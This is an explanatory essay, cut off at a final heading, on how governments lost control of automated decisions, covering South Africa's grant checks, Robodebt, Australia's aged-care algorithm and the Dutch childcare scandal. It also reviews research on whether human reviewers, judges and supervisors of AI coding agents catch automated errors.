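A computer compares each applicant with government records of tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. It also checks with the banks how much money came into the applicant's account that month, and the application is refused if the amount is above a limit, which has been 624 rand since August 2022. The bank check overrides the government records if they disagree. If a woman's brother sends her 700 rand to pay for a family funeral, this counts as income and she loses the grant.

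Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and about 69% succeeded in both months, so approvals fell mainly because fewer people applied under the new rules. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the drop in approvals to the new digital process, but the new rules also cut the income limit from 595 rand to 350. The online-only rule may have kept some people from applying. Campaigners say it shuts out about 14% of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

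The best-known estimate of wrongful refusals comes from a 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit. Officials had said the unemployment records were one to two years old. Because people change jobs often, SALDRU calculated that checks against these records might wrongly refuse 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. Nobody had checked the individual cases, so the true figure could be quite different.

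Appeals should have revealed the errors, but the rules did not let applicants submit new evidence, so an appeal mostly repeated the same check on the same sort of data. The woman in the example could not have submitted a letter from her brother. At a hearing in August 2026, the campaigners' lawyer said that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99% fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Given the limits on appeals, that failure rate is weak evidence that the original decisions were correct. The state's lawyer answered that people learn why they were refused and can then correct their records. That would not help the woman, because her bank record was accurate.

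Two civil society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court. Their case included 79 testimonies, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The government replied that the bank check was one of its most accurate tools and that such a large programme needed safeguards against fraud. Its lawyers also argued that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which government staff could never do by hand. Without automation, many people might have waited months for the grant in 2020.

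The High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Judge Twala accepted that the programme's scale created a risk of abuse, but found the "fully automated" bank check unfair, unreasonable and unconstitutional. The social security agency had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala ordered the government to accept applications at its offices, count only regular income and allow new evidence in appeals. He also struck down the database checks.

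Twala went further and found that officials kept the checks in order to save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but budgeted for only 10.5 million. If he is right, officials had not lost control of the system, since its errors helped to keep spending within the budget. The applicants had lost control, and so perhaps had the public, because a faulty check was doing the rationing that ministers would otherwise have had to defend openly. (Australia's Robodebt relied on similarly crude income data.)

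The High Court let the government appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, and its judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones or digital skills. The government told them that complying with the High Court's order could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (allAfrica, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). In late November the court had still not ruled. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028 (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

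### Why some systems lasted

| System | Who could correct a mistake | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | Schools, on narrow grounds | Withdrawn after four days |
| YouTube and Facebook removals | YouTube's reviewers on appeal, Facebook's only sometimes | Reviewers returned, and automated removal continued |
| Stanford's vaccine formula | Hospital managers | Dropped on the day of the protest |
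| English and Welsh tracing app | Users, by ignoring it | Closed in 2023 |
| China's health codes | Local officials, who could also abuse them | Mostly dropped in December 2022 |
| Togo's Novissi | Applicants had little to dispute | Payments ended |
| South Africa's grant checks | Officials, using the same sort of data | Still running, with a court ruling pending |

These systems are well known because they failed conspicuously or because researchers studied them closely, so they are weak evidence of how often pandemic algorithms worked, though they are more useful for explaining why some disappeared and others stayed.

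Technical complexity explains very little about how well these systems worked. Stanford's formula and South Africa's bank check are simple enough to work out by hand, and both excluded people they were supposed to help. Novissi used the most advanced methods of the group and did better than the realistic alternative.

It mattered more whether the people harmed could see that others had the same problem. A-level pupils all got their results on the same morning, and Stanford's trainees could talk to each other at work. A South African applicant receives a refusal alone and may assume it is correct. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because South African campaigners organised, collected evidence and won in court, and the checks are still in place nearly two years later.

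The other difference was the cost of going back, since a government can drop a bad algorithm in a week if correcting its errors costs little. England already had a second set of grades, and using them cost the government little directly. Stanford only had to reorder a queue. South Africa would need staff and offices to take applications in person, and above all it would have to pay millions more people.

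The tracing app and Novissi served people comparatively well because both offered something that the state could not otherwise have provided in time, and neither took away a benefit or freedom that people already had. Researchers also compared each with a realistic alternative, which nobody seems to have done for South Africa's checks before they became law.

Most of the emergency systems ended with the emergency because tracing and health codes were no longer needed. South Africa's poverty remained, so the grant continued and its vetting became part of permanent law. The government now plans a longer-term scheme called Basic Income Support, which officials designed with the grant's rules in mind. allAfrica reports that they hope to send it to the cabinet by the end of March 2027, and will have to revise it if the appeal court rules against them.

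## How do institutions lose control of decisions they are still responsible for?

An official who decides cases one at a time can bend a rule that does not fit. Software usually takes this freedom away from the official. In a 2002 article on "system-level bureaucracies", the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that this freedom passes to the people who design the system.

"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces two Dutch services, student grants and traffic fines, through three stages. The services began as what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucracies, in which officials dealt with people directly and used their own judgement. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handled each case but entered it into a program that led them through the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program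 decided ordinary cases, and the remaining staff built the software, managed the process or answered questions from the public.

Designers gain discretion because laws are seldom exact enough to program. Suppose a law gives a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and one student rents a converted garage at the end of her parents' garden. A caseworker would decide only whether she qualifies, while a designer has to choose a rule for every such student, perhaps years before any of them applies. If the program compares the student's address with her parents', the designer may not notice having made a policy decision.

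Caseworkers can also be arbitrary or prejudiced, and a program at least treats identical entries identically. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) calls the bias of individual officials "retail bias" and the bias of a shared system "wholesale bias". A wholesale error affects far more people, though it may be easier to correct once found.

The institution stays responsible throughout, and often its caseworkers do too. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff rarely choose the software they must use. Their managers expect them to work faster while checking suggestions from a model they may only partly understand. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that make large numbers of similar decisions, and most documented failures come from such agencies.

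### Rules hidden in software

The US Social Security Administration decides disability claims by answering five legal questions, such as whether the claimant could still do their old job. The examiners who make the first decision must use a program called eCAT (Electronic Claims Analysis Tool). It takes them through the questions screen by screen and produces the agency's official explanation of the decision.

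In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) argues that a program examiners use to explain their decisions can change policy without anyone announcing it. If the program's screens have no place for a line of reasoning that the law allows, the explanation will leave it out. A judge who reads the file later can't tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or never had the chance to use it.

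The agency did once change the program in a way that affected examiners' reasoning. In version 9.0, it stopped them from "inadvertently" settling claims with rule 204.00, which generally treats people who can still do heavy work as not disabled. The example is weak evidence of harm. The change removed one ground for refusing people, and if examiners had been applying the rule by mistake, it made their decisions more lawful. Claimants who appeal far enough also get a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, who can take new evidence, so the screens matter most to people who accept an early refusal.

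Talbert gives a stronger example from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which used a risk assessment program to recommend whether to detain or release people. The agency removed "release" from the program's possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. If the agency had issued a written order never to recommend release, everyone would have recognised it as a policy. US agencies must usually give public notice of a binding rule and invite comments before adopting it, but the agency made this change through a software setting.

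He proposes a fairly modest remedy. Agencies would disclose how a mandatory tool closes off options, without having to publish its code, and would check whether a major change needs public consultation. He would apply this only to tools that affect benefits, liberty or other legal interests, limit lawful reasoning across many cases, and shape the record that courts see.

### No power to override

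An American disability examiner still makes the decision, even when the screens guide it closely. In Australian aged care, by contrast, a qualified assessor interviews an older person who wants help at home and enters the answers in a questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Two algorithms then set the person's funding and place in the queue. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* explains that the assessor helps write a support plan but cannot change either result.

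Funding for people trying to stay out of a nursing home has eight levels, worth from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. A result one level too low can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

The government did this because a royal commission on aged care had called in 2021 for a single assessment process, money was limited, and two assessors could judge the same person differently. An algorithm gives the same funding to everyone with the same answers. But two people with the same answers may have different needs, and an assessor's judgement would help in those cases.

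Internal papers in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show how the human role shrank. In 2023 the department tried out the questionnaire in 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, mainly to see whether they could support a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding, and said it had not examined whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. Two years later, the department prepared answers to questions for its own staff. It cited the 22,000 assessments first when explaining how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer use clinical judgement.

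From 1 November 2025, assessors still had an override button, which they could use to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, but not to move a person from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. The department planned to monitor how often each assessment organisation used it. The department explained the limit by saying that the Aged Care Rules defined the levels so strictly that nobody could lawfully approve a different one. But in an October 2025 email, an official had written that the Rules set out only two layers of the calculation and omitted the equations for a third, which adjusts for factors that make a case more complex.

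Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were given a lower level of support. iTnews reports that a Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review since November. By June the number was 989, compared with 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year, according to HelloCare (2026).

Few of the early reviews changed the decision. When the department had received about 800 requests, officials testified that 24 of the 181 completed reviews (13%) had led to a different decision (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*).

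Reviews cover very few people. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that the new system was faster and fairer, and that assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026. Well under 1% of those led to a request for review. But older people often don't know how their answers produced their funding level, and cannot easily tell whether it is wrong. If the algorithm got only 2% of those assessments wrong, it would affect 5,000 people in six months.

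Nobody knows how often the algorithm that assesses older Australians is wrong. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that an outside organisation had checked the data behind the algorithm, but no independent clinicians had checked its results. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes. These examples cannot give an error rate, and the group's members have a financial interest in higher funding.

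The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had run the system unreasonably, and he called the tool a "technological black box". EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that he did not test whether its clinical results were correct. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result. He also doubted that the department understood the law it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

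The department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian. This gap is serious because the system has no overrides, so its results depend entirely on the answers assessors enter. An assessor who expects an unfair result may also be tempted to adjust the answers, the only part they control. If many did so, the department would lose the accurate records it needs to improve the algorithm.

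The Senate has tried to restore the override. In July 2026 it passed a bill that would have required the tool to support professional judgement, not replace it. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored the bill (Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*). The House of Representatives rejected it, and in August the Senate passed a non-binding motion to abolish the tool (Aged Care Insite's *Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool*).

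Assessors still have to accept the algorithms' results. In late November a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law so that clinicians could override them, then extended its inquiry to November 2027 (HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). The government prefers a narrower remedy. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

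### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Anderson also found that the department had ignored two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automation. From 2015 to 2019, Robodebt compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records mostly gave annual totals, so the program assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

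In a simplified example, a person earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and lives on a benefit for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights, in work | Next 13 fortnights, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
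| Correct cut in benefit | None, as no benefit paid | $0 |
| Cut after averaging | None, as no benefit paid | $425 |

The last figure, 425 dollars, is half of 1,000 − 150. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt is 13 × 425 = 5,525 dollars, even though the person reported every fortnight correctly.

Averaging can also hide an overpayment. Someone on benefit all year who earns 300 dollars every second fortnight should lose 75 dollars of benefit each time, or 975 dollars in total. Their average income is exactly 150 dollars a fortnight, so the formula shows no overpayment. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, but the people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year are those who move in and out of work.

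A wrong estimate would have done less damage if officials had treated it as a reason to investigate. Before Robodebt, compliance officers who found a mismatch could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, benefit recipients had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes for a job they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or had lost their payslips, the program could use the average and raise a debt. Bill Shorten, who later became minister for government services, said the scheme was "all about relying on one fact", the mismatch between the two incomes (iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*).

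This greatly reduced the work needed to raise a debt. Officials had previously carried out about 20,000 reviews a year, and at its height the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at at least 1.76 billion dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people.

The institution had several warnings. Catherine Holmes's royal commission report of July 2023 describes legal advice from 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other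 people with the same problem could not learn from them.

Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In November 2019, the government finally conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt, when it settled Deanna Amato's court case. Officials could have stopped the program at any time before then, but staff no longer routinely checked a person's pay records before demanding money, and officials had disregarded the people who told them about the consequences.

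### Suspicion scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the account later. In 2013 its tax authority began to use a model trained on past cases to score how likely applications were to contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model used lack of Dutch nationality as one sign of risk.

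Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model did not tell them why it had chosen a family. An official who knows that something is suspicious but not what it is has no particular fact to check. They may ask for every receipt and contract until one is missing. (They may also trust the score too much, a tendency called automation bias.)

When parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of childcare costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back, so a missing receipt could be ruinous. A family that had received 12,000 euros and could not document its last 200 euros of fees might have to repay all 12,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this approach for years, but in October 2019 it ruled that the law had allowed the authority to demand a proportionate amount instead.

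Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry found in December 2020 that officials, lawmakers and judges had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned a month later.

It is unclear how many of these families the model selected. Many came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, in which officials stopped payments to all of an agency's customers. Under the all-or-nothing approach, even selecting families at random would have ruined people, when a false alarm could otherwise have meant just some tedious paperwork. The model made the selection discriminatory, and the staff who might have objected could not see the reasons for its choices.

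### Secret methods and missing staff

Sometimes an institution cannot examine a calculation because a supplier owns it. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a product that uses test scores to estimate how much each teacher helped their pupils progress. Its supplier, the software company SAS, treated the method as a trade secret, so the district could not itself check the ratings it used in decisions about dismissal.

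The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district had said it would not promptly correct a single wrong score, because recalculating would cost money and might change every other teacher's score. Later that year, the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

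A public body can avoid this by requiring access in the contract. But it can also withhold information that it already has. The Australian health department had access to its own aged care equations, and an official wrote in October 2025 that experts could examine them. The department did not publish information about the algorithm until a year later.

Institutions can also lose the people who would do the work if the software failed. When Michigan introduced its automated unemployment system in 2013, it reportedly cut about a third of the agency's staff. For almost two years, the state used the system to accuse claimants of fraud without any person reviewing the evidence. It took money from their wages and tax refunds to recover the supposed debts.

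Michigan's staff could still do the work by hand when they had to. They eventually reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. This is evidence against the claim that such losses of control are hard to reverse. But correcting mistakes this way was very slow, and some of the people affected had gone bankrupt by then.

### Would people have done the same by hand?

Perhaps these were failures of policy and law that the software only made bigger. In every case, a choice made by people caused much of the trouble.

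| Case | What people had chosen | What they could no longer see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| US disability claims | A mandatory program with a fixed set of options | Judges could not see which arguments the screens had left out |
| US immigration detention | No recommendations of release | The public had no announced rule to object to |
| Australian aged care | Equal funding for equal answers, without overrides | Assessors could not stop a wrong result, and the department did not know how many there were |
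| Robodebt | Annual averages as proof of debt | Staff often did not see the pay records that would have disproved a debt |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Full repayment for small faults, and nationality as a sign of risk | Reviewers could not see why the model suspected a family |
| Houston's teachers | Test scores as a measure of teaching | The district could not check the calculation |
| Michigan's fraud findings | Accusations without a human review | No one saw how weak the evidence was before the penalty |

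The objection fits the Dutch scandal best. Officials applied the harsh repayment rule themselves, courts approved it, and much of the selection involved no model. The objection also fits aged care fairly well. A government could produce the same complaints by giving assessors a printed points table and forbidding them to depart from it.

This argument is less convincing for Robodebt. Averaging was just as unlawful when officials did it by hand, as they sometimes had. But officials had reviewed 20,000 cases a year, and the program did that many in a week. Working by hand, many officials would also have seen payslips that contradicted the average. Automation made it practical to apply the policy to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the step at which staff were most likely to notice the mistake.

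Rules built into software are also harder for staff to resist than written instructions. Staff who dislike a written instruction can argue about it, make a quiet exception or show it to a journalist. But they can't choose an option that is missing from the screen, and they may not know it ever existed. This helps an institution when its staff are careless or biased, but harms it when they would have been right to object.

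People at the top of these institutions lost much less control than the people below them. Australia's ministers could have ended Robodebt years earlier, and Houston gave up its unverifiable scores once a court case made them hard to keep using. Australian aged care assessors will regain the power to override the algorithm if both houses of parliament vote for it, but so far only the Senate has.

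## Does a human reviewer keep an automated decision under control?

When people object to an automated decision, the usual remedy is to have a person check it. The Australian senators who want clinicians to be able to override the aged care algorithms assume that clinicians would mostly override wrong results. Experiments and office records give this assumption only limited support. Reviewers catch some of a program's mistakes, miss many others, and overturn some correct results. Whether they do more good than harm depends on how often the program is wrong, how much time they have, and whether they have information that the program lacks.

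### When review reduces errors

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to decide 10,000 claims, and a person reviews every result before it takes effect. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the program is wrong in 5% of 10,000 decisions, it makes 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors fix 150 of them. If they also overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct results, they add 190 new errors, and the office ends up with 540 errors instead of 500.

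These reviewers leave 98% of the correct results alone, but correct results outnumber errors by 19 to one, so the reviewers would have to catch more than 38% of the errors to reduce the total number of errors. Only 150 of their 340 overrides are right, so they add more errors than they correct.

The table shows what the same reviewers would do with better and worse programs.

| Program's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Added | Errors after review |
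|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

With the most accurate program, even reviewers who caught all 100 errors would do more harm than good. Reviewers might learn to override a reliable program less often, but they would have to override it very rarely to keep up with its improvement.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If the 10,000 results are all refusals, each error that reviewers fix gives someone money they were entitled to, and each error they add pays someone who did not qualify. Suppose a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The 150 corrections then count as 450 and outweigh the 190 new errors. This is a good argument for checking refusals more closely than approvals, as Medicare's WISeR programme does.

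The office's own records would show 340 overrides but not which were right, so researchers look for cases where they know or can estimate the correct answer.

### Trusting the machine too much, too little or selectively

Much of the early research was about flying. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves.

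This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, people miss a problem, as the students did, because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

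People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than people. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated this in 2015 with forecasts of business students' performance. But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

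Both findings could be true if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust after seeing them make a mistake. The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of automation bias mostly used tasks with an answer that people could in principle find, such as diagnosing a fault, while studies of aversion mostly used predictions of human behaviour, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong.

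A third possibility is selective adherence, following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023, in which participants received predictions of how well teachers would perform. Participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert, which is evidence against a special bias towards machines. But in the second experiment they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

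*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared evidence of this kind with 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that called for human oversight. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. He also concluded that the policies make faulty algorithms look safer than they are. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

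### Bail judges and hotline staff

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, and recommends release or detention, but the judge can disagree. In one court system, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The judges also had information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health.

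This extra information did not help most judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges' discretion is therefore worth keeping, but a court that gives every judge the same freedom to override the algorithm also gets the mistakes of the other 90%.

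The measure has limits. Nobody can see whether a detained defendant would have offended if released, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate it. A judge might also release someone out of mercy despite knowing the risk, and a measure of accuracy would count this as a mistake if the person then offended.

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. The program marked the reports with the highest risk of a child's removal from home as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval.

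A fault then made the program misread some records, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what staff had done. Most errors were small, but some moved a report across the threshold for mandatory investigation.

Staff partly corrected for the fault. They investigated 66% of the reports that the program marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families then offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low and 15% of the rest, which suggests that staff had picked out families who needed help.

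Staff still investigated most of the families the program had wrongly marked. They also dropped about a third of all marked reports, though this was not necessarily a mistake, because they were supposed to consider more than the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had heard the phone call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the program existed. The type of error may also explain the difference from the judges. A person can discover that a record shows no earlier reports about a family when there were five. A judge who disagrees with a risk score usually has no such fact to check and is making a competing prediction. If this explanation is right, reviewers are more useful for catching bad data than for correcting predictions.

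### People and AI together, or either alone

To see whether such cases are typical, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experimental studies in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They measured the gap between two groups with Hedges' *g*, which is expressed in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

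People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Combining the two led to gains on tasks where people outperformed the AI and losses on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

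AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied widely between experiments, and many participants did a task with an AI's help rather than checking a finished decision.

These figures can support either side of the argument. An AI system will probably improve the work of clerks who used to decide cases unaided, but having clerks approve the decisions of a system that is already better than they are may make the results worse.

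### Recruiters and supervisors of AI agents

A large study of recruiters gives a more favourable picture of human involvement. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by software, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 job searches over 27 months. They calculated the ratio of a woman's chance of being contacted to a man's, where 1 means equal chances.

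| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |

The figure for software alone is hypothetical and assumes that Jobindex simply contacted the top candidates on each list. Recruiters who checked the list corrected part of its imbalance, even though the site hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates they contacted from the list and 0.876 among those they then found through their own searches.

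Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the job seemed, so the gap between the last two rows may reflect different kinds of job. The study measures only gender balance, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired, so the figures do not show whether the recruiters chose better candidates than the software did.

Supervising an AI agent is in some ways harder than checking a name on a list, because the reviewer has to judge a long piece of work. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. Two of the tasks contained a planted error that the automatic checks would not reveal. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

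Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

In two other tasks the error was obvious because the code failed the checks. This seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and across the whole experiment participants did about equally well before and after an obvious failure.

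Professionals take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. That shortcut would have missed every hidden error in the experiment. But the developers also exercised control earlier, by setting limits before the agent started and agreeing a plan with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes research in which agents got better results when they worked with a person, though in tests with simulated users the work took more steps.

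### Why review gets worse over time

Careful review takes a lot of time. Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 cases takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. At 15 seconds per case, the total falls to about 42 hours. An office that automated its decisions to save money has a reason to prefer the quicker review. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

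In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers are therefore likely to catch a smaller share of errors as a program improves, which makes the bottom row of the first table optimistic. Kaya and Bogers recount earlier research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones.

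Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make this worse, because an agent may ask for permission so often that its user approves requests without reading them. They call this "approval fatigue". They also repeat a 1983 warning from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to take over. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania had learned to assess families without a score, but nobody knows whether staff who join later will be as good at spotting a wrong score.

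Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. The economist Alex Albright compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not just responding to new information. Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm had also favoured release.

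Public pressure does not reliably make people use algorithms better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and the number of defendants who broke the rules before trial changed little. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. It may matter whether people expect to explain their reasoning or only to face consequences for a bad outcome.

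### Blame without control

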